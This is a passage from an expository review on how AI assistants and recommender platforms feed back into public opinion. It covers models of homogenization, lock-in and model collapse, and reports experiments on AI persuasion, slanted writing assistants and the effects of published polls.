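A platform can also carry influence between people who never meet. Wu and colleagues considered a platform that observes only some people and predicts the average of their opinions for everyone else. A change in one observed person's independent opinion then shifts the opinion of an unobserved stranger, even if the stranger ignores all friends, as long as the stranger's r is above 0. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone who browses five products and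 buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day gets a recommendation for that laptop.

Deliberate steering spreads in a similar way. Wu and colleagues considered a platform that keeps making the same false prediction for one person and predicts everyone else accurately. They proved that, in a network where everybody knows everybody, the false prediction's effect on someone who doesn't respond to the platform at all grows with everyone else's r. The accurate predictions reflect the distortion from one round's conversations and carry it into the next.

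Wu and colleagues ran simulations on two real friendship networks, one of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same restaurant and one of 2,163 members of the social network Pokec whose profiles gave their attitudes to smoking. With r set to 1 on the Yelp network, the variance fell to nearly zero under all four prediction methods tried. The simplest of the imperfect methods took the opinions of 80 percent of the users as known and predicted their average for the other 20 percent. The friendships and starting opinions came from real data, but the influence was simulated. Most runs drew r from a distribution centred on 0.9, which is very high, and the researchers did not estimate r for any real platform.

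### What changes when everyone draws from one distribution

A calibrated assistant of the kind defined at the start draws its answer from the distribution of opinions in the whole population, rather than predicting what a particular user thinks. In effect, each user hears the opinion of a random stranger. Views can therefore mix even if people never talk to each other, and the outcome depends on how users respond to the stranger's opinion.

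If people switch to the model's answer with probability r and otherwise give their independent opinion, the expected shares follow the weighted average from the previous section. A calibrated model therefore leaves the car-free streets split at 60/30/10, even though some residents' answers change. At r = 0.2, about 11 percent of residents give an answer that differs from their independent opinion. Among those who independently want no change, 18 percent give another answer, and an equal number of people from the other two groups switch to "no change".

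People can also compromise. Suppose the question has a graded answer, such as what percentage of central streets to close to cars, and each person averages their independent opinion with a random draw from the model, giving the draw a weight of r. The average answer across the population stays the same. For the variance, let V₀ be the variance of independent opinions and V the variance of the opinions that the model currently matches. Since the draw has nothing to do with the person's own opinion,

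next variance = (1 − r)² × V₀ + r² × V.

At a stable point the next variance equals V, so V = V₀ × (1 − r) / (1 + r). The variance falls to two thirds of its original value at r = 0.2 and to one third at r = 0.5. Views become more alike even though the model fits the latest survey exactly in every round.

If half of the residents independently want to close 20 percent of the streets and the other half 80 percent, then at r = 0.5 half of all residents answer 50 after one round, though nobody gave that answer before. After many rounds the answers spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the two camps are no longer visible in the survey. At r = 0.2 the camps remain visible but move closer together, into the ranges 20 to 32 and 68 to 80.

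An assistant that told everyone the population average would reduce the variance to (1 − r)² of its original value. At r = 0.2 that is 64 percent, compared with 67 percent for the calibrated assistant, so when people compromise and feedback is weak, calibration hardly protects against homogenization. The difference is larger at r = 0.5, where 25 percent of the variance remains with the average-reporting assistant and 33 percent with the calibrated one.

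Independent opinion stops the variance from falling further. If people instead average their current opinion with the model's answer and have no independent opinion to return to, each round multiplies the variance by (1 − r)² + r². At r = 0.2 this factor is 0.68, so about 2 percent of the original variance is left after ten rounds, and the population eventually converges on the average opinion. If people switched to the model's answer instead of averaging with it, the share holding each opinion would stay the same.

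The effect also depends on which population the developer calibrates to. When everyone in the two-camp city draws from the citywide distribution at r = 0.5, the gap between the camps' average answers shrinks from 60 points to 30. If each camp had an assistant calibrated to its own members, the gap would stay at 60, and any variety within each camp would shrink according to the formula above. Calibrating to groups could therefore preserve a society's divisions while making each side more uniform.

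### Evidence counted twice

In these averaging models, people give the system a fixed weight. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if that weight depends on how confident the system appears. Their model concerns questions with a right answer. A group of N agents, one language model and N − 1 users, tries to estimate an unknown number, and every agent takes a new, noisy measurement of it each round.

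Agents combine estimates by Bayes' theorem. Each estimate comes with a precision, which is one divided by its variance, and a more precise estimate counts for more. In each round the agents do the following:

1. Each agent averages all its own measurements so far. The precision of this private estimate grows by the same amount every round.
2. Users combine their private estimate with the model's latest estimate, and the model combines its own with those of all the users.
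3. The result becomes the estimate that each agent reports in the next round, with a precision equal to the sum of everything that went into it.

The error in the second step is that users treat the model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes what they reported earlier. The same error occurs when the model updates on the users' estimates. Each piece of evidence therefore returns to its source and is counted again as confirmation, as in the log-odds example.

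A trust matrix records how much each agent trusts the others' stated precision. An entry of 0 means one agent ignores another, and an entry of 1 means it takes the other's stated precision at face value. In the version with one language model, users don't talk to each other, so the only entries that matter are λ₁, the model's trust in each user, and λ₂, each user's trust in the model.

Suppose the model's stated precision rises by one unit without good reason. Each user's precision then rises by λ₂ units, and the model adds λ₁ times each of the N − 1 users' increases to its own, so the original unit returns as (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ units. If this product is below 1, the unjustified confidence fades, real measurements accumulate, and everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the errors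 in the early measurements become permanent. In this case the feedback strength r is no longer constant and climbs towards 1.

Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the group's estimate approached the truth. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value.

"Wrong" here means inexact, and the error may be small. Their equations imply that at a product of 1.1, the weight of new evidence falls by roughly 5 percent a round, so the final estimate is about as accurate as a simple average over 42 rounds of measurements. With a hundred people measuring, that could be very close to the truth. At a product of 4, the final estimate is only as accurate as an average over about three rounds. A more serious problem in both cases is that the group stops learning. Even at 1.1,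 a measurement from round 100 has less than a hundredth the weight of one from the first round, so if the true value changed, the group's estimate would hardly change.

With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. With a million users, the threshold falls to 0.001, but Qiu and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that lock-in is almost certain for any popular assistant, because people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. Whether a large user base makes lock-in likely therefore depends on how trust changes with group size. If the language model gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), so that all users together counted as one person, N would cancel out, and lock-in would require users to trust the model more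 than they trust themselves.

The model in this theory also gives every user the same pooled estimate and level of confidence, whereas a calibrated assistant gives different answers to different users. A calibrated assistant could cause lock-in this way only if users treated its answers as new evidence about a fact.

### A hundred simulated people and one authority

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played each of 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people believed the authority had expertise, but its only information came from them. In each round, the authority read everyone's belief statements and broadcast one statement combining them. The people then revised their beliefs according to an assigned level of trust.

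The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether the *Citizens United* ruling on political spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's failure to retire betrayed her own ideals.

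Another language model scored every statement from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end of the scale. After 200 rounds, opinion on all four topics had converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same result across 8 runs. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly packed around 0.9.

Averaging would explain why opinions converged, but it would have left them near 0.5. They most likely moved to the extremes because of a bias in how GPT-4.1-Nano summarised or revised beliefs. Qiu and colleagues note that language models favour popular beliefs. Even a slight bias could accumulate over 200 rounds, as in the earlier example of a biased model and a public with no independent opinion.

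All the participants were copies of one model, so a quirk of that model could look like a social consensus. Real people differ much more in how they read a statement and in how stubborn they are. Qiu and colleagues observed that some beliefs became more hedged instead of reversing, and that how often this happened depended on the language model they used.

The simulated people also received no new evidence from outside. Lock-in means that new evidence no longer changes a belief, so the simulation demonstrates convergence but not lock-in. Qiu and colleagues list adding new empirical evidence among the improvements they would like to see. Separately from the simulation, they looked for falling diversity in the logs of real chatbot users.

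### When consulting the system is cheaper than finding out

So far, r has been a fixed number or a result of trust. It could also depend on cost, as in the model in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024). This model represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with rare or unconventional knowledge in the tails. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, or less for an AI-assisted sample from the centre only. They choose whichever seems to offer the better return. All samples become public, and public knowledge is estimated from the 100 most recent.

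With a 20 percent discount on AI-assisted samples, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. In the basic version, the distance then stayed constant, partly because people who see that the tails are neglected can profit by exploring them. When Peterson added turnover between generations, the distance jumped by a similar amount whether a new generation arrived every 3 rounds or every 20.

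The result depends on the system leaving out the tails of the opinion distribution. A perfectly calibrated assistant would include them, so in principle this mechanism would not operate. In practice, a view held by one person in a thousand would come up in about one conversation in a thousand, and current calibration methods are far too rough to reproduce such small shares accurately.

Easy access to AI answers could also reduce independent thinking. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, modelled people whose efforts to solve their own problems also add slightly to the community's knowledge. In their model, an AI system that gives good personal advice makes this effort unnecessary, and shared knowledge stops growing or shrinks. Beyond a certain point, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. Better ways of pooling what humans learn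 make such a collapse less likely. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues against this model that the outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI becomes available, which nobody has measured.

People may protect themselves by checking what they copy. According to a summary in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population in which people could learn for themselves, copy each other, or copy an AI system that tracks the population's average. They started from Rogers' paradox, a result in the theory of cultural evolution. Copying spreads because it is easier than learning for oneself, but it leaves the population no better off because copiers depend on others to discover when the world has changed. This remained true when the AI system was added. The population did benefit when people could override the system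 by learning for themselves after copied behaviour had failed.

This safeguard works for questions such as which crop to plant, where failure is visible. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether a tax is fair, because someone who copies an opinion may never encounter anything that counts as failure.

### Retraining on what users choose

To avoid the expense of surveying people about their opinions, a developer could instead generate several outputs, let users pick the one they like best, and train the next model on their picks. The resulting shares of each opinion can be very different from those a survey would find.

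Suppose 60 percent of users firmly prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. The model gives A with probability p, and each user sees K answers drawn from the model and picks one. Users who see nothing they like have to pick from what is there. The next model's share of A is then

0.6 × [1 − (1 − p)^K] + 0.4 × p^K.

If users see two answers at a time, the model eventually gives only A, even though 40 percent of users still prefer B. With three answers, A's share of the model's answers settles at 80 percent, with four at about 68 percent, and with ten very near the 60 percent of users who prefer it. When users see few answers, supporters of B often see only versions of A, and the training data then record them as choosing A. This happens more often as the model gives fewer B answers.

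Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, worked out the general case for a large number of options. When some choices follow one preference and the rest follow another, the model keeps producing both kinds of output, and the share of each approaches the frequency with which the corresponding preference is applied. The match is exact only in the limit where the outputs favoured under one preference have no appeal under the other. Earlier theory had assumed that everyone's choices follow a single preference, in which case the model collapses onto whatever that preference ranks highest.

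Both results take preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users' tastes drift towards the model's typical output. If the training data consist only of outputs that users picked, an output with a large enough head start eventually takes over and preferences settle on it, so the outcome depends on the starting point. If developers mix in enough reference data from outside the loop, the model and preferences converge to a single equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The reference data play the same role as independent opinion in the averaging examples.

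An assistant that makes choices on users' behalf can have a similar effect. *LLM Biases* (2026) models training data in which some of the choices come from the deployed assistant, and proves that the choices become more concentrated with each round of retraining. As the switching example shows, this would not happen if the assistant's choices exactly matched the mix of users' own choices, but ordinary assistants tend to favour a few options.

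*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, ACL 2026) comes closest to a laboratory test of such loops. Wang and colleagues trained real language models for several generations, each on the previous model's output. They also simulated one user reaction, in which people whom the model serves badly stop using it and their queries disappear from the next training set.

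In one task, models continued news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and the experimenters then lowered the left-leaning share each round. They scored bias as the fraction of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning, on a balanced test set where the ideal score is 50 percent. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at the start and after three rounds:

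| Training method | Training text | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep adjusting the latest model | Human | 56% | 60% |
| Keep adjusting the latest model | Model-generated | 56% | 71% |
| Restart from the base model each round | Human | 56% | 61% |
| Restart from the base model each round | Model-generated | 56% | 65% |

The shift in whose articles the models learned from was the same in all four cases, so most of the added bias came from training on generated text. Restarting from the base model limited this bias. Text quality also declined with generated data. In a separate task, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems narrowed but overall accuracy fell, so a smaller gap between groups can mean that the model has become worse for everyone.

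Wang and colleagues tested several remedies. Keeping all the earlier data, including the original human text, slowed the growth of bias on the news task but did not reverse it. On a second task, which measured a preference for non-creative answers, this approach worked nearly as well as using real data. Their own method generates several responses to each prompt, scores them for quality and signs of bias, and takes more examples from the shrinking group. It came second on the non-creative answers task and first on the news task, but the news score is partly based on similarity to the article's real continuation, so the method still requires human text.

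No humans took part in the loop, and the experimenters set the rate at which the left-leaning articles disappeared. The experiment shows how a model responds to a shrinking group of users, but not that real users would leave. Calibrating to a random-sample survey would avoid much of the problem, since pollsters can still reach people who have stopped using the assistant.

### Which assumption leads to which outcome

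The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people respond and what the system gives them.

| What people do | What the system provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to its answer with probability r, otherwise give their independent opinion | A draw from a calibrated distribution | Shares stay the same |
| Average its answer with their independent opinion | A draw from a calibrated distribution | Average stays the same, variance falls to (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the original |
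| Average its answer with their current opinion | A draw from a calibrated distribution | Consensus at the average |
| Average its answer with their independent opinion, without talking to friends | An accurate prediction for each person | Nothing changes |
| Do the same, but also talk to friends | An accurate prediction for each person | Variance falls as r rises, with consensus as r nears 1 |
| Treat its answer as independent evidence | One pooled estimate that includes their own evidence | Lock-in if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is above 1 |
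| Buy its answers because they are cheaper | Samples from the centre only | Rare knowledge thins out |
| Pick a favourite from a few outputs | A model retrained only on the picks | The majority's share grows and may reach 100 percent |

For a calibrated assistant, the most important difference is between switching and averaging. In switching, some people adopt the model's answer and the rest keep their own, while in averaging, most people move part of the way toward the model's answer, often to positions that few of them held before. Both can shift a group's average by the same amount, so researchers can't tell them apart from the average alone, but they can by comparing each person's answers before and after consulting a model.

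## Experiments on whether AI assistance changes what people think

An experiment can estimate the feedback strength r of a single exposure. The researcher compares people who used a model with a control group, then divides the difference between the two groups' opinions by the difference between the model's opinion and the control group's. If 40 percent of the control group supports a proposal, the model always argues for it, and 52 percent of its users support it afterwards, r is (52 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.2.

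The most direct measurement comes from a nonpolitical task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 33 percent of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. This switching corresponds to an r of about one third. But the researchers had told participants that the algorithm was trained for the task, and it makes more sense to defer to a machine about faces than about the death penalty. The task also allowed only two answers, so participants could not move partway toward the algorithm's.

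### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word.

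In a survey afterwards, 35 percent of the control group said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of people who had written with the favourable assistant and 26 percent of those who had written with the critical one.

The estimate of r has to account for how consistently the assistants took their intended side. Human judges found that 86 percent of the full sentences they suggested did so. If yes counts as 1, no as −1 and a neutral answer as 0, the control group averaged 0.02, the two assisted groups averaged 0.20 and −0.15, and the assistants averaged roughly 0.8 and −0.8. This gives an r slightly above 0.2 in both directions. When an assistant finished a sentence the writer had begun, only 62 percent of its suggestions took the intended side. If writers mostly saw such suggestions, the same shifts imply an r of 0.3 to 0.4.

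Each assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts by 0.29 on the same scale, more than it shifted the opinions they reported in the survey. This gives an r of 0.3 to 0.4 even if we treat the assistants as strongly slanted. Calibrating a model to online posts is cheaper than running surveys, but it would therefore create stronger feedback. Convenience explains some of the shift in the posts, since those finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, but those that took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20.

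Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions before the writing task, and they picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Several of the same researchers addressed both problems in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). It consisted of two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

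In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the opinions of people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the control group's, on a five-point scale. If the control group averaged 3 and the assistant argued for 5, r was a little under 0.25. The roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggested text also shifted. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. Their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect.

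The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group's positions did not change.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The result gives little reason to expect much from an obvious safeguard for a calibrated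 assistant, a label explaining that its answers mirror public opinion. Nobody yet knows how long the shifts last, since both experiments measured only short-term effects.

### How suggestions redirect a writer's thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, showing each a replay of their session, and reanalysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

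Writers usually start by searching their memories for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer had finished a thought, and the writer turned to reading it and deciding whether to agree. Those who accepted a suggestion usually reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but kept its main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Participants' standard for agreeing was low. One, who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they didn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

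The logs support this account. The median assisted writer took a quarter of their words from the assistant but finished only 10 percent sooner, which suggests that much of the time saved on typing went into reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as online bullying, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by about 4, and the odds that writers covered it in text they wrote themselves by 1.65.

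Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued whatever the writer had already typed, so someone who brought up bullying unprompted would also have received suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and still suggests an influence. Users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than the control group did, and users of the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

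Bhat and colleagues connect their findings to research on self-persuasion, in which arguments people develop themselves influence them more than arguments they hear. This could explain why co-writing had more effect than the list of arguments. Some participants who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, so the assistant set the topic even when it failed to persuade them. An assistant calibrated to public opinion could also set the topic, with each writer starting from randomly drawn considerations. Bhat and colleagues caution that the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant taking sides.

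### Conversations designed to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position and measured participants' agreement on a 100-point scale. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message it wrote. Giving the models information about the user added less than half a point on average. Telling them to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested.

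*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The AI systems beat crowd workers by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

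Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This is a problem for calibration because a calibrated assistant might make more claims for one answer than for another. Suppose independent opinion is evenly split, and people switch to the model's answer with probability 0.3 when it argues for yes but only 0.2 when it argues for no. Otherwise, they give their independent opinion. Even with exact recalibration every round, yes would settle at about 53 percent. If people kept their current view instead of returning to an independent opinion, the share answering yes would keep growing until it included nearly everyone.

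How long the effects last matters more to the feedback loop than their initial size, because months may pass before the next survey. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the longest follow-up so far. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

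| Experiment | Shift straight afterwards | Rough r | Rough r later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* | 33% of disagreements | 0.33 | unknown |
| Jakesch and colleagues, survey answers | 9 to 10 points | 0.2 | unknown |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | nearly 0.5 on a 1–5 scale | under 0.25 | unknown |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 10 points | 0.2 | 0.07 to 0.08 after a month |
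| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 12.9 points | 0.26 | 0.04 after 5 to 10 months |

The last three rows assume that opinion would have averaged the midpoint of the scale without the model, and that the model argued for one end. If people already leaned towards the model's side, the same shift would imply a higher r.

These values apply to people who consulted a model about the issue. If one person in five does so once, the r for the whole population is about 0.05 at first and below 0.01 months later. Wu and colleagues centred most of their simulations of predictive platforms on an r of 0.9, which is far higher.

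Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than a single one. Suppose someone has one such conversation a month, always with the same slant. If each conversation closes 26 percent of the remaining distance to the model's position, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives each month, that person would eventually be about 15 percent of the way to the model's position just before each conversation and 37 percent just after. No experiment has tested whether repeated conversations add up like this. A calibrated model's answers would also vary between conversations, so much of their effect on any one person's average position would cancel out.

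Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but effects on attitudes did not predict effects on actions. Opinion surveys could therefore miss part of a model's influence.

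### Conversations that loosen beliefs

Language models can also weaken beliefs that have stopped responding to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues later showed that language models can persuade people to believe such theories too, so the direction of the effect depends on what the model argues.

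*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 participants, found that GPT-4 could make people hold their political attitudes less strongly, but not more strongly. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that hearing an opposing view from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards the other side, perhaps because people are less suspicious of bias in a chatbot than in a human.

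In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study with 83 participants, 59 percent changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 percent after talking with a balanced one. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests a limit to the effect. Its chatbots argued from political values in conversations with 336 participants. Moderates seemed most open to these arguments, while some people with extreme views held firmly to their positions when the chatbot disagreed. If this holds more widely, a calibrated assistant would mostly change the opinions of moderates.

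All these chatbots were instructed to persuade or to take a particular stance, but models can also change people's opinions without such instructions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in reply to simple questions, shifted readers' social and political opinions.

The largest test of ordinary models is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group chatted about travel. The models were not told to persuade. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

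For each of 65 proposals, the researchers compared the average shift with the result of an earlier deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, questions experts, discusses the issue in small groups, and then answers the survey again. Shifts after talking with a model tended to go in the same direction as shifts after deliberation, which is moderately reassuring about the views the models move people toward. The six models also had similar effects, so people who choose different products may still be influenced in much the same way.

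Deliberation had reduced the standard deviation of answers by 0.13 points on an 11-point scale and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, by contrast, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points and the partisan gap didn't measurably change. The models may not have caused the rise, since the difference from the control group fell just short of statistical significance.

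This result bears on the choice between switching and averaging. The standard deviation did not fall by anything close to a fifth, as it would have if everyone had moved a fifth of the way towards one common answer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why opinions did not converge, though they did not test this. A sycophantic assistant resembles a platform that predicts each user's own opinion, and in the simplest theoretical models such a platform leaves opinions unchanged.

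### Learning what other people think

Researchers have studied the effects of published polls for much longer than those of chatbots. Polls tell people how many others hold each view, and in this respect poll experiments come closest to what a calibrated model conveys. They are a better match for an assistant that reports these shares than for one that gives answers in proportion to them, because a user who hears a single randomly drawn answer doesn't learn how common it is.

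People sometimes follow majority opinion on policy questions, but they often ignore it. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, found that telling people how much public support a policy had influenced their own attitudes, though how much depended on the issue. An earlier version, *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reported that learning a policy had little support made people less favourable to it, but learning it had a lot of support didn't make them more favourable.

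LSE EUROPP, a politics blog of the London School of Economics, describes an experiment that resembles the full feedback loop between public opinion and language models. Later respondents saw how earlier ones had answered, so conformity could have built up as the survey went on. But people who saw the running results gave much the same answers as people who didn't, on issues that included refugees and vaccination. The one sign of a bandwagon effect was that respondents who revised their beliefs about what others thought of vaccination also tended to move their own attitudes towards the majority. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people who were ready to update one belief may have been readier to update the other.

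How much agreement a poll shows may explain some of the mixed results. *Economic shock and the erosion of COVID-19 precautionary behavior in Canada* includes an experiment in which Canadians saw polling on how long others expected to keep taking precautions. Polling that showed broad agreement raised people's own expected compliance by 0.13 standard deviations, almost entirely by changing what they expected of others. Polling on avoiding in-person contact, which showed a divided public, had no detectable effect. Bandwagon effects are easier to produce with precautions against a virus, since one person's effort is worth more if others make it too.

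A poll's effect also depends on whose opinions it reports. In *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), charts of public opinion shifted viewers' opinions towards those of the group they identified with. A chart broken down by party could therefore pull each party's supporters towards their party's average, which for the most extreme members meant becoming more moderate. An assistant that reported opinion by group could have the same effect.

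Reactions against the majority are rare in these experiments. If people mainly conform, an assistant that accurately reports the share holding each view could change those shares more than one that gives each answer as often as people hold it. When an assistant's answers on car-free streets follow the 60/30/10 split, people who switch to its answers leave the split unchanged. If one resident in ten instead read those figures as a poll and joined the majority, support for broad expansion would rise to 64 percent. The evidence suggests that most people wouldn't react to a poll this divided, but they could react when opinion is more lopsided.

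### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a model calibrated to opinion shares. Hewitt and colleagues used models without a deliberate slant, but nobody had fitted those models to the public's answers. The running poll described by LSE EUROPP did match its respondents' answers, but it involved no assistant and no arguments.

The experiment wouldn't need a new kind of language model. A program could draw an answer at random from a survey's results and instruct an ordinary assistant to argue for it. A suitable design would have these steps:

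1. Ask participants a question with a graded answer, such as what percentage of central streets to close to cars.
2. Assign them at random to an unrelated chat, an assistant that argues for a random draw from the survey, an assistant that always argues for the most common answer, or an assistant that reports the shares.
3. Ask the question again immediately and several months later.
4. Update each assistant with its own group's latest answers and repeat with the same people.

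Because the draws are random, r in the second group is how many points a participant's later answer rises for each extra point in the answer drawn. Suppose the draws have a standard deviation of 30 points and people's later answers vary by 20 points for other reasons. Then about 1,400 participants, a small sample by the standards of recent persuasion research, would be enough to detect an r of 0.05 four times out of five.

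Individual answers would also show whether people switch to the assistant's answer or move part of the way towards it. The same people need to take part in every round, because new recruits would bring opinions the assistant hadn't influenced, which would hide a slow drift.

Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could give every group the same new evidence, such as the results of a traffic study. If the groups with assistants then changed their minds more slowly than the control group, the difference would measure the drag on opinion that the theory predicts.

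## Experiments on whether AI assistance makes writing and expressed views more alike

Texts can become more alike in their wording, their arguments or the positions they express. Suppose two residents write to the city in favour of car-free streets, one because traffic noise keeps him awake and the other because her children can't cross the road safely. An assistant that rewrites both letters in the same polished phrases makes their wording alike but leaves their arguments different. If it also suggests cleaner air as a reason to both residents, their arguments become more alike too. If it turns a third resident's objection into a balanced list of pros and cons, it changes the position the letter expresses, and anyone counting the letters would underestimate the opposition.

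Many experiments measure similarity by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 11 people whether pairs of model responses were meaningfully different. For requests for advice or opinions, a word-based measure correlated at 0.69 with the majority's judgement, and an embedding-based measure at 0.79. Language models told to look for different views agreed with the majority every time, though on only 15 pairs. A fall in embedding diversity is therefore a reasonable sign that texts have become more alike, but it doesn't show whether the writers now take the same side.

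### Wording and ideas

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with suggestions from the pretrained model GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. The researchers reduced every essay to its key points and calculated its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic. Similarity averaged 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant.

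Both models supplied about a third of the text, so the amount of help can't explain the difference. InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. The result gives some reason to expect a calibrated model to homogenize writing less than an ordinary assistant does. But each condition had only 100 essays, and the variety scores for essays written with GPT-3 mostly fell between those of the other two groups, so the experiment may have missed a small effect from GPT-3.

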